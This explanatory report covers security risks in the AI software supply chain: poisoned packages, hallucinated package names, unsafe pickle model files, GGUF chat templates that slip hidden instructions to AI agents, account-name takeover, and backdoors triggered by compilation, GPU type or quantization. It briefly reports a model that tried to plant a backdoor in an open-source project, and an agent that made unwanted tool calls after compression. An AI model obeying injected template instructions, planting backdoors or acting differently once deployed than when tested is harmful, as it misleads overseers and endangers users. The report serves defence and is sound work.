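In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the French AI company Mistral's package for calling its models. In the same campaign, they tampered with more than 170 JavaScript packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the malicious code in mistralai 2.4.6 ran when a program imported the package. LiteLLM also connects its users to Mistral's models, but it was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the package. Attackers also compromised Lightning, a library for training models, and xinference, a program for serving them, in 2026.

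In one earlier case, in December 2022, an attacker exploited the nightly builds of PyTorch, the test versions that its developers publish every day. These builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own registry. The attacker put a different package with the same name on PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. The attacker's package collected files from users' home folders, including keys for logging in to other machines. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or alter any of PyTorch's code.

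In December 2024, attackers targeted Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images. They exploited a weakness in the project's automated jobs on GitHub to add a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. After the developers removed the first malicious versions, the attackers used an old PyPI access token that the project had not cancelled to publish two more.

### Did any model's answers change?

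The analyses of the LiteLLM attacks describe theft and remote control, but no change to a model's weights, prompts or answers. If the hospital had repeated its test of 2,000 letters on an infected machine, the model would probably have scored 95% again while the malware copied the hospital's passwords. A validation test measures what the model does, so it can't detect other software on the machine stealing data.

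However, nobody can rule out that some machines were changed. The October version started a background program that looked up a server address every hour, then downloaded and ran code from that server (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). The package doesn't show what code the attackers sent to any particular victim. *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the GitHub page where the program looked for the address was already gone on the day of the attack.

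Changing the model's answers would not have been technically difficult. A proxy handles every prompt and answer, so malicious code in it could add an instruction to each letter or send the letters to another model. Stolen Hugging Face tokens with upload permission could also let an attacker replace the weights that other people download. The attackers seem to have preferred stealing credentials, which they can use or sell at once, and the theft doesn't make a product behave strangely in front of its users.

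### Packages that a model invented

The attacks on LiteLLM used a package that people already trusted. Most malware on PyPI instead arrives in new packages, often with names similar to popular ones so that people who mistype a name install the malware. Attackers can also exploit coding assistants, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. They can register an invented name and wait for another programmer to get the same recommendation.

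Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models and checked every package the models recommended. About 20% of the recommendations were for nonexistent packages, with more than 205,000 different invented names. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and about 22% for open-weight models.

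The attack only works if models produce the same made-up package name repeatedly. When Spracklen's team gave the models the same prompt ten more times, 43% of the made-up names appeared every time. An attacker could therefore find good candidate names by asking a popular assistant many ordinary programming questions.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that language models often recommended a Python package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist. As a test, he registered an empty package under that name. Users downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months.

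The models in both studies are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current assistants. An assistant that looks up each name on PyPI before installing it will detect a missing package. But once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds, so somebody still has to check who published the package and when. Assistants may also do harm without an attacker. A report in August 2026 described a model that tried to plant a backdoor in an open-source project during testing.

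### Would pinning or waiting have helped?

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package an application needs, including the indirect ones. When the hospital installs from it, pip rejects any file with a different hash. A lock file from before the attack would have protected the hospital in both March and October. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" is not a substitute, because it records only names and version numbers.

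A lock file made during the attack would not have helped. If the programmer had updated her lock file at noon on 21 October, it would have recorded the hash of the malicious version 1.107.0. On every machine where she used that lock file, pip would then have accepted the malicious package for as long as a copy was available.

Version labels provide less protection than hashes, because a label's owner can point it to different code. When TeamPCP attacked Trivy, it also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of a companion tool that runs Trivy on GitHub. Any project that then used one of those labels received malicious code, even if the label had been safe for months. Docker labels have the same weakness. In October, the malicious LiteLLM image appeared under "latest" and "main-stable" as well as its own version number.

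LiteLLM would also have needed to pin the tools it used to build its package. If its pipeline had pinned Trivy to the hash of an older version, it would not have installed the malicious one, but it would also have missed any later security fixes to Trivy.

Another option is to wait before installing new package versions. pip and uv, a faster alternative, can ignore any version published in, say, the last three days. PyPI removed each malicious LiteLLM version within three hours, so this setting would have protected anyone who installed LiteLLM with either program.

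It would not have protected users who ran the newest Docker image, since pip doesn't control those downloads. It also would not have stopped LiteLLM from installing the malicious version of Trivy, which came through a Linux installer.

Waiting to install new releases also relies on somebody else finding the problem in time. In March, the first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and all 13 reports came from concerned users. If everyone waited three days, discovery would depend more on researchers who examine new releases, such as those at Upwind, who can find malware that starts stealing immediately. Attackers could respond with code that does nothing for a month, although researchers might still find it by reading the files.

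### Would a safer release process have helped?

Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature, lets projects publish packages without a stored password. When a project's approved GitHub job is ready to publish, PyPI gives it a credential that soon expires. This would have made the March attack much harder, because the attackers stole a password that was still valid when they used it. Trusted Publishing only helps if developers also delete their old credentials, which the Ultralytics project had not done.

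Publishing only through such a job does not protect a package if an attacker controls the right GitHub accounts. LiteLLM was already using Trusted Publishing at the time of the October attack, and the attacker did not need a PyPI password. With control of those accounts, the attacker could change the job, start it and approve the result. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), published by Mozilla.ai, which makes a competitor to LiteLLM, therefore goes too far when it concludes that with this method "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package".

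Isolated builds run each step of the pipeline in its own environment, with only the credentials it needs. With this setup, the malicious scanner in March could still have read the code, but not the publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff made this separation one of their main changes afterwards.

In October, the separate release repository slowed the attacker down. Its approval rules blocked the first attempt, and the attacker had to switch them off, which left more traces. But the rules gave little protection because the attacker controlled the owner's account, which could override every rule on GitHub. Wang points out that the attacker could also have removed the requirement for the physical device, even if LiteLLM had not relaxed it.

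Two ordinary precautions would have blocked this route. LiteLLM could have cancelled the master key in May, when staff had already identified it as exposed. It could also have given the agents a token that only allowed them to propose changes.

The hospital can limit its own losses in a similar way. A charting tool doesn't need to run on the server that holds the model, the patients' letters and the cloud keys. If the tool ran on a separate machine with none of these, malware in it would have much less to steal.

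### Would the October release have carried valid provenance?

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was built. PyPI can supply this record for packages that developers publish through Trusted Publishing, as an attestation, a signed statement of which repository and automated job published the file. Users can then notice a release that did not come through the project's normal route.

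The March versions did not come through that route, but LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so a missing attestation would not have looked unusual at the time.

The October release did come through the normal route. LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A user who checked the Docker image's signature against the company's public key would have had no reason to reject it. If the pipeline attached a PyPI attestation, that would also have been valid, because LiteLLM's real release job published the file. But the job used the attacker's source code, which a record of who published the file would not reveal.

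A more detailed record could have helped if it had named the source repository. Software that compared this name with the expected one would have caught the extra hyphen in "Berri-AI", which a person might miss. The record would also have to come from a system the attacker could not alter.

In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored key to sign its releases. Attackers can no longer steal that key, but the change would not have prevented the October attack, because the company's own pipeline did the signing.

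Comparing the package with the public source code would have exposed the attack without relying on any signature. Singh did this after the release and found that the source archive on PyPI matched a public version of the code except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in genuine releases. The fifth added a line to a configuration file, telling the build program to include a folder called "cook", which held the malware. The attacker left this folder out of the source archive, so it appeared only in the ready-built packages that most people install. An automatic comparison would have to allow the four harmless edits and still flag the fifth.

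## Is it safe to open a downloaded model file?

Suppose the hospital has fixed the version of every package and now wants a newer model. Its programmer finds one on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, where anyone can open an account and upload. The file is several gigabytes and should contain only numbers. Whether she can open it safely depends largely on its format, because some formats store a model as instructions for Python to carry out.

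### Files that contain instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. It can save almost anything because the file records steps for rebuilding each object, which Python follows when it loads the file. Most steps are harmless, such as creating a list. But one kind of step fetches a function by name from the software on the machine, and another runs that function on values stored in the file. Legitimate model files use both, for example to turn a block of raw numbers back into a grid of weights. Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with models. If an attacker's file names a function that runs system commands, Python will run the attacker's commands with the permissions of the person who opened the file.

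This happens while the model loads, before the hospital can test it on any letters. The same file may also contain working weights.

Some attackers distribute malicious "model" files that contain no weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by the pseudonymous researcher halaali198 (2026), describes a 10.2 KB pickle file that posed as a language model. It opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days. Some of Hugging Face's scanners had found no issue with it, and the rest had not yet finished.

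Pickle files are common because PyTorch's standard save function produces them. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other ways of saving a model that also let an attacker insert code, including joblib, dill and H5.

### What safetensors changes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to store model weights without executable code. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a header of at most 100 MB, which describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format cannot call functions, so a file contains no code for the loader to run.

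Safetensors is now the default format on the Hugging Face hub, and its developers are working with PyTorch's to build it into PyTorch. However, *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined every repository there with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% still contained pickle files in March 2025. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in downloads of such repositories from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month over the two years to March 2025.

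The figure of 2.1 billion downloads overstates the danger. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors version, and the count doesn't show which version people loaded. The other 400 million or so were from repositories with only pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found 29 pickle-only models among the hub's 100 most downloaded.

Safetensors also covers only the weights, but a downloaded model can contain other files. Some models include Python code, which Hugging Face's library runs if the user sets the "trust_remote_code" option. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack in November 2026 that relied on this option. The malicious code ran before the library read any weights. An AI agent had built the model, and 14 seconds after the upload the malware ran on the agent's own machine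 and published the agent's keys. The same account then uploaded a second model that had no weights, and the hub showed no warning about it. Investigators found no outside victims.

In May 2026 attackers copied the description of an OpenAI model almost word for word and added a loading script that fetched password-stealing software. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the copy was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories. It had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but the attackers probably inflated this number to make the model look trustworthy (The Hacker News, 2026). Users had to start the script themselves, so the format of the weights made no difference.

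### Restricted loaders and scanners

People who need a pickle file have two main protections. A restricted loader follows the file's steps but refuses any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch's restricted loader, called "weights_only", has been the default since version 2.6. A scanner examines the file beforehand and flags anything suspicious. Most scanners look for functions on a forbidden list, while a few load the model in a test environment and watch what it does.

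Kellas's team tested these tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested them on 3,000 malicious files they had built to escape detection and 3,000 harmless ones.

| Tool | Malicious files missed, Kellas (of 84) | Harmless files blocked or flagged, Kellas (of 252) | Malicious files missed, Pradhan (of 3,000) | Harmless files blocked or flagged, Pradhan (of 3,000) |
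|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 | 16 | 3,000 | 0 |
| PickleScan (scanner) | not tested | not tested | 3,000 | 0 |
| ModelTracer (scanner that loads the model) | 40 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| Fickling (scanner) | not tested | not tested | 0 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 | 961 | 54 |
| PickleBall (restricted loader) | 0 | 51 | not tested | not tested |

ModelScan did well on the first set but caught nothing in the second. Earlier scans had already caught 82 of the 84 files in the first set, so that test can't show how often scanners miss undiscovered malware. The second set shows how scanners perform against an attacker who has studied them. Fickling's perfect score isn't very useful, because it also flagged 94% of the harmless models.

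Hugging Face runs five scanners on uploaded models. When Pradhan's team uploaded samples of its three kinds of file, one scanner flagged two kinds and none flagged the third.

PyTorch's restricted loader was much stronger. All 961 of its misses were files of that third kind, which work only if the victim has also installed a package the attacker supplies. But the loader refused at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas's team examined. (The higher share in the table comes from a sample of specialised libraries whose models contain unusual objects.) Users want their models to load, so some libraries, such as flair, which finds names in text, switch the protection off.

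Kellas's team built PickleBall to avoid this problem by making a separate list for each library. The tool reads the library's source code, works out which functions a genuine model would need, and allows only those. It loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader, and typically slowed loading by less than 2%. The team warns that an attacker might still combine permitted functions into something harmful.

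### When the safeguard has a hole

PyTorch's restricted loader has also had flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes one that let a malicious file run commands even with the restriction on, in every version up to 2.5.1. In the advisory, listed as OSV's *PyTorch* in another public database, the finder pointed out that PyTorch's official documentation treated the restricted mode as safe. The people most likely to rely on it were therefore careful users who had read the documentation and switched the restriction on.

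PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, but a second one became public in January 2026. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt the computer's memory and might then run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed it. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, as still vulnerable. A hospital that had pinned PyTorch at 2.5.1 to preserve its validated configuration would have both flaws.

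The restricted loader is still useful despite both flaws. To exploit either one, an attacker has to know about it and find someone using an old version, whereas an unrestricted loader runs the code in any malicious pickle file. Safetensors avoids both flaws because it doesn't use pickle.

### One mistake in several servers

Pickle can also make a server vulnerable even if it never opens a pickle file. Large models run as several processes, often on different machines, that send each other messages. Some serving programs encoded these messages with pickle and accepted them from any sender, so anyone who could reach the right network port could run code on the server by sending it a message.

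Oligo Security first found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and later found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. Programmers had copied some of it directly. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

Meta replaced pickle with a plain text format in October 2024. Nvidia added a check to verify who had sent a message, and Modular switched to another message format. vLLM's fix was its new engine. Most users who had upgraded to version 0.8.0, which also changed sampling settings, already had it. When The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve had none.

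Oligo's researchers also found thousands of ports on the public internet that used the same messaging software, some of them clearly on working model servers. This shows careless exposure, but the researchers did not test how many of the ports were vulnerable.

### The November 2026 GGUF models

Most people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF, a format that puts the weights, settings and chat template into one file. GGUF weights are plain numbers, as in safetensors. Most software runs the template in a restricted environment where it can only arrange text. JFrog knows of one case in which loading a GGUF file could run an attacker's code, and it affected only old versions of the llama-cpp-python package.

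A template that can only arrange text can still do harm, because it controls the model's input. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

The first account, Mir2k, uploaded two models that accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. The attack had three stages:

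1. The attacker added a Windows program for remote control and password theft to the end of each file, after the last of the weights. A GGUF file states where its weights end, and loading software ignores anything beyond that point. At this stage, the templates were clean.
2. On 26 November, a few days after the first upload, the attacker replaced both templates. The new ones told the model to begin every answer with a certain command.
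3. If a user copied the command into Windows, it found the model file on the computer, extracted the hidden program and started it.

The second account, timdedid, uploaded three identical models aimed at AI agents that can run commands. When a message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Neither the user nor the model's publisher would see this text in the chat window.

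Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected. Loading the files did nothing by itself, and people who downloaded Mir2k's models before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that activated it (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title is therefore an upper limit at best. The hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026), so the scan found about one malicious model in every 45,000, but it could only find tricks that Düzgün knew to look for.

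Antivirus programs and the hub's pickle scanners flagged none of the five. Pillar Security had warned in July 2025 that the hub's scanners didn't check templates for hidden instructions. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) found one of the files still available that day from Ollama, which also distributes models. It had been downloaded 173 times there, and its hash matched that of the malicious file.

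Safetensors would have prevented half of Mir2k's trick. Its loader rejects a file that contains anything beyond the declared weights, so the program could not have been hidden in the file. The template would still have worked, because safetensors models carry the same kind of template in a separate file.

The hospital would probably have noticed Mir2k's template at once, since its software expects one word and would have received a command. A template triggered only by a rare phrase, like those in Fogel's experiments, would be much harder to spot. Someone who reads the template can find either kind, and templates are usually short. Several programs also let users supply their own reviewed copy instead of the one in the file.

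### When a name changes hands

On Hugging Face, a model's address is made up of the account name and the model name, and many programs download whatever is at that address when they start. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address.

If the owner deletes the account, the download fails until someone takes the name, and an engineer may notice. A transfer is more dangerous because the download keeps working. Suppose a small company trains the hospital's model, and a larger company buys the small one. The larger company moves the model to its own account, and the hub redirects requests from the old address, so nobody updates the address in the hospital's software. Later the larger company deletes the old account. If an attacker registers the old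 name and uploads a model, the redirect stops and the hospital gets the attacker's model the next time it downloads.

Saraf and Balassiano showed that this worked on two large cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models whose original owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each platform, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, and gained access to the machine that ran it. Google had marked the model on Vertex AI as verified for deployment. After the researchers reported this in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking them. The researchers also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, which have no such scan.

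### Which defence would have stopped which attack?

Besides using safe formats, restricted loaders and scanners, the hospital can isolate the model on a machine that holds no valuable keys and can't open connections to the internet. It can also download a fixed revision, which is one exact version of the repository identified by a hash.

| Case | Safetensors only | Restricted loader | Scanning | Isolation | Fixed revision |
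|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file posing as Qwen2 | Yes | Very likely | No | Limits damage | No |
| Flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader | Yes | No | Unknown | Limits damage | No |
| Copied flaw in model servers | No | No | No | Yes, if outsiders can't reach the ports | No |
| Malicious Python code beside the weights | No | No | Missed at least one | Limits damage | No |
| Mir2k's GGUF models | Partly | No | No | Yes, on a separate server | Yes, if fixed before 26 November |
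| timdedid's GGUF models | No | No | No | Yes, if the agent has no internet access | No |
| Taken-over account name | Stops code, not altered weights | Stops most code, not altered weights | Unreliable | Limits damage | Yes |

Isolation helps in every row because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. A reverse shell is useless if the machine can't connect to the attacker. Mir2k's command searched the user's computer for the model file, so it would have found nothing if the model had been running on a separate server. In the Vertex AI demonstration, the researchers reached only a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. But isolation doesn't protect the model's answers. If someone swaps in a model that labels cancer referrals "routine", the isolated machine will still output those wrong labels.

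A fixed revision protects against later changes, but not against a file that was malicious from the start. After a takeover, the attacker's repository would not contain the revision the hospital requested, so the download would fail instead of delivering the wrong model. For this to work, the hospital has to specify the full hash, not a label such as "main". OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also passes on the advice to keep a copy in trusted storage, which removes the need to download the model again. A valid signature alone would not be enough, because a new owner of an old name can sign files too.

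If the model the hospital wants exists only as a pickle file, the programmer can open it once with an up-to-date restricted loader, on an isolated machine that she wipes afterwards, and save the weights as safetensors. Then only the new file and a template she has read need to go to the server that handles patients' letters.

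## Can a model pass its tests and then turn harmful when compiled or moved to other hardware?

Suppose the hospital has its new model as a safetensors file, along with a chat template that the programmer has read. Nothing in the file can run commands, and its hash matches the publisher's. The weights could still be designed to cause harm. Researchers have built models that behave well in the form people usually test but misbehave once someone compiles them, compresses them or moves them to another chip, even when every tool involved works as intended.

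### What a compiler changes

A deep-learning compiler represents a model as a graph of operations, merges some of those operations to simplify the graph, and translates the result into instructions for one kind of chip.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of merging. Their model has two operations, which together compute

((0.1 · x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1

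The compiler works out the constants in advance and replaces both operations with one:

0.1 · x + 0.2

The two formulas are equal on paper but can differ in floating-point arithmetic. With three significant digits and x = 97.6:

- Original: 9.76 + 0.3 = 10.06, which rounds to 10.1. Subtracting 0.1 gives 10.0.
- Compiled: 9.76 + 0.2 = 9.96.

The compiled version happens to be exactly right here, but it doesn't match the version that somebody tested.

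Chen and colleagues measured such differences in three image networks, with three widely used compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) on a CPU and a GPU. They ran 100 pictures through each network before and after compilation. The scores changed by less than a millionth in all 18 combinations of network, compiler and hardware, and the label stayed the same for every picture tested.

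### When a small error cannot change the answer

A simple rule shows which answers are safe. Suppose compilation moves no score by more than e. The highest score, s(1), can then fall to s(1) − e at worst, and the second-highest, s(2), can rise to s(2) + e at most. The answer cannot change if

s(1) − e > s(2) + e

which is the same as

s(1) − s(2) > 2e

If "urgent" scores 2.00, "soon" scores 1.90 and e is 0.01, the label can't change, because the gap of 0.10 is well above 0.02. If the gap were 0.015, the label might change, but only if the two scores moved towards each other by nearly the maximum amount.

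The rule is only as reliable as the value of e. The hospital can measure the largest change on its 2,000 test letters, but the next letter might produce a larger one, though this is unlikely with an ordinary model. An attacker who designs the weights can get round the rule by making the gap almost zero for a chosen input or by making e enormous for inputs that contain a trigger. An attacker who controls the compiler doesn't need to do either.

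### A malicious compiler

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea behind Ken Thompson's altered compiler to machine learning. It modifies the TVM compiler to add a trigger detector to a model during compilation. When the detector finds the trigger, the compiled program gives the attacker's answer instead of the model's.

In text, the trigger could be the spacing between successive uses of the word "and". Seven gaps of up to nine tokens each give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns. The one the team chose did not occur in Wikipedia. In images, the trigger was a faint pattern in a small patch. The backdoor worked every time and didn't affect inputs without the trigger.

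This attack doesn't change the weights, so inspecting them won't reveal it. Comparing the model's answers before and after compilation reveals it only if a test input contains the trigger. A valid signature doesn't protect against the attack if the signer unknowingly used the altered compiler. In one compiled text model the team examined, the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines. The team thinks an investigator could find it only by knowing what to look for.

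The attacker has to get the altered compiler onto the victim's machine, slip malicious code into a real compiler project, or persuade people to download precompiled models. Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models, as well as proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify.

### An honest compiler and a crafted model

Chen and colleagues put the whole attack into the model's weights and used unaltered official compilers. They didn't need to find a compiler bug like the one that affected Claude on TPUs.

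The attack relies on activation functions, which most networks contain. A common kind passes on numbers above a threshold and blocks those below it. The attacker designs a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, that pushes some of the network's internal numbers higher than normal pictures do. The original and compiled versions compute slightly different values for these numbers, and the attacker sets the threshold between the two versions' values.

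Suppose the original model computes 5.000001, the compiled version computes 5.000003, and the threshold is 5.000002. Only the compiled version passes the number on to later layers, and only when the trigger is present. The attacker trains those layers to give a chosen label when they receive the number and to behave normally otherwise. The compiler's error is tiny, but the later layers amplify it into a large change in the final scores.

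The team tested this attack on six image networks, using the same three compilers on a processor and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label no more often than chance. After compilation, it produced that label for 100% of the images in 20 of the 36 combinations of network, compiler and hardware, and for at least 96.6% in the rest. Without the trigger, at least 99.9% of the labels were the same before and after compilation. The crafted networks were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but someone who downloads a model usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

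Before compilation, four backdoor detectors rated the networks about as clean as untouched ones, which is unsurprising because the backdoor did not work yet. Scanning the compiled version is harder. Neural Cleanse, one of the four, searches for triggers by gradually adjusting images, and a compiled program usually lacks the code to calculate which adjustments to make.

The attacker doesn't always have to know which compiler the victim uses. In one network prepared for ONNX Runtime on a processor, the backdoor also worked fully under every other compiler and chip tested, although results for other networks varied widely. An attacker can also target one combination of compiler and hardware. In another experiment, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but only at chance level in the five other settings.

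The attack also worked about 99% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two small text models, using an innocent-looking sentence as the trigger. Chen and colleagues did not try it on large generative models, which usually run in 16-bit arithmetic with varying batches. Those conditions would make the compiler's errors larger but also harder for an attacker to predict.

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor without removing it. In three networks, the success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with chance levels of about 10%, 10% and 1%.

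### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

Chen and colleagues also looked for inputs whose labels change when an ordinary model is compiled with a compiler nobody has tampered with. They compiled 100 of the most popular image models on Hugging Face with PyTorch's compiler. Starting from 100 ordinary pictures, they adjusted the pixels until a model's top two scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed the label. If it did, they replaced as many pixel values as possible with random ones while keeping the label change in at least 80% of cases. They call the pixel values that had to stay a natural trigger, and found one in 31 of the 100 models.

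This shows that normal compilation can change the decisions of respected models, and that the change can persist even when the picture is heavily altered at random. It doesn't mean that 31 popular models contain backdoors. Nobody planted these triggers, and the researchers needed full access to each model to search for them. The triggers also covered much of the picture.

The practical danger is also small because someone who can alter a picture precisely enough to make two labels' scores almost equal, as this method does, could usually alter it slightly further and change the label in both versions. Image networks have been known for years to be vulnerable to such adversarial inputs. The natural triggers would mainly help an attacker who wants the tested version to give the right answer while the running version gives the wrong one.

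One of the models, Microsoft's ResNet-50, had more than 220 million downloads. That shows the model is widely used, but it doesn't show how often compilation has changed its answers. The search found nothing in the other 69 models, but they are not proven safe because it may have missed something.

### The chip as the trigger

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, built networks that label the same picture differently on different GPUs. This could matter if a hospital tests a model on one type of GPU and runs it on another. Anyone who tried to reproduce a wrong label on the test GPU would get the correct label instead.

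The attacker chooses a target picture and trains the network until its top two scores for that picture are almost equal, changing the weights as little as possible. The attacker then tries tiny changes until rounding puts one score ahead on one GPU and the other score ahead on another. Some of these changes only reorder the weights, which makes no mathematical difference, and others flip a few bits. For one network, the near-tie alone made two GPUs disagree in 56% of attempts, and the extra changes raised this to 96%.

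The team attacked three image networks on five Nvidia GPU setups, with 100 attempts for each pair of setups. In 32-bit arithmetic, the average success rate for the vision transformer was between 94% and 98%, depending on the GPU. It was 100% for the other two networks, except when ResNet-18 ran on an A100 and a virtual partition of an A100, which gave bit-identical results and so left no difference to exploit. Kernels that give the same bits on every chip should therefore block this attack, if they cover the whole model.

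The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an accuracy test would probably not reveal the change. Higher-precision arithmetic gave no protection, although 32-bit arithmetic makes accidental differences between GPUs much rarer.

The attack made each network misclassify only pictures that the attacker had chosen in advance. Its success rate stayed above 50% with up to four unrelated target pictures, but it became ineffective with more. It was harder to make one GPU give the wrong label while all the others gave the right one. That worked in 90% or more of attempts for most combinations of network and GPU, but in only 64% to 69% for the vision transformer on three of the GPUs.

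Möller and colleagues tested four defences:

- Adding noise to the input worked only above a certain level. The backdoors survived changes of up to about 1,000 times the smallest step that the number format allows, then quickly stopped working. A new photograph of the same object would probably differ by more than that.
- Changing the batch size was unreliable. Depending on the network and GPUs, success stayed near 100% or fell to about 50%, 20% or zero.
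- Running a 32-bit network partly in lower precision left success rates of about 25%, 20% and 10% for the three networks.
- Fine-tuning on clean data worked best. After a single training step, at most 6% of the backdoors still worked, and after three steps fewer than 1% did.

They recommend changing the model before use, for example by fine-tuning it. This works better here than against Chen's attack, probably because a near-tie for a single picture is easy to disturb. But fine-tuning produces new weights, so the hospital would have to test the model again, and the model's hash would no longer match the publisher's.

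### Models that turn harmful when compressed

Compilers and chips change only the rounding of a calculation, but compression changes the model's weights. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary computer.

In the simplest version, the software rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step s. Every weight w in the range

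q − s/2 < w < q + s/2

becomes q. With a step of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore turn into the same compressed model, and they don't all have to behave like it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, used this to hide bad behaviour in language models. They trained a model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move without rounding to a different value. Then they retrained it to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The resulting model behaves well at full precision, but compressing it in one of the formats the attack targets recreates the misbehaving model exactly.

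One test model was StarCoder-3B, which writes computer code. On tasks designed to reveal four types of security flaw, 82.6% of the attacked model's code was free of those flaws at full precision, but only 2.8% was after 8-bit compression. The original model had scored 70.5%, so the attacked version looked like an improvement before compression. Other attacked models, once compressed, refused up to 39.1% of harmless requests or mentioned McDonald's in up to 74.7% of their answers.

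The attack also works on the GGUF formats, even though their rounding steps are fitted to each block of weights, which makes the exact safe range for every weight hard to calculate. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that rough estimates of these ranges are enough. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B in five GGUF formats, one at a time. At least 99.7% of the code it wrote was secure at full precision, compared with 13.5% to 20% after compression. When they prepared one model for nine formats at once, 11% to 44% of the code from the compressed versions was secure.

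They also trained four small chat models that complied with at most 15% of harmful requests before 4-bit compression and 75% to 94% after. The attacker can leave the compression to an innocent volunteer, who converts the published model to GGUF and uploads the harmful version under a trusted name.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. Neither model swapped the terms for friendly and hostile forces when tested at 16 bits, but after compression the models swapped 56% to 85% of them. The exact percentages are uncertain because the messages were artificial, each experiment ran only once, and the models had little more than a billion weights. General translation quality also fell by two to six points on a 100-point scale, which a strict test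 might have detected.

Software can compress a model as it loads, without creating a separate file. In *AGENTQ* (2026), an AI agent had to calculate the return on an investment. At 16 bits it called the right tool and stopped. With 4-bit compression it also made unwanted calls to a tool for submitting diagnostic data, in all ten runs. Because the compression happened during loading, the weights on disk were identical in both cases, and a hash of the file could not have shown which version was running.

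Switching to another compression format sometimes reduces the harmful behavior. Dardini and colleagues prepared one translation model to swap terms when compressed to an 8-bit format, and in that format it swapped 84% of them. It still swapped 46% in one 4-bit format, but only 5% in two others. Their second translation model swapped few terms in any 4-bit format.

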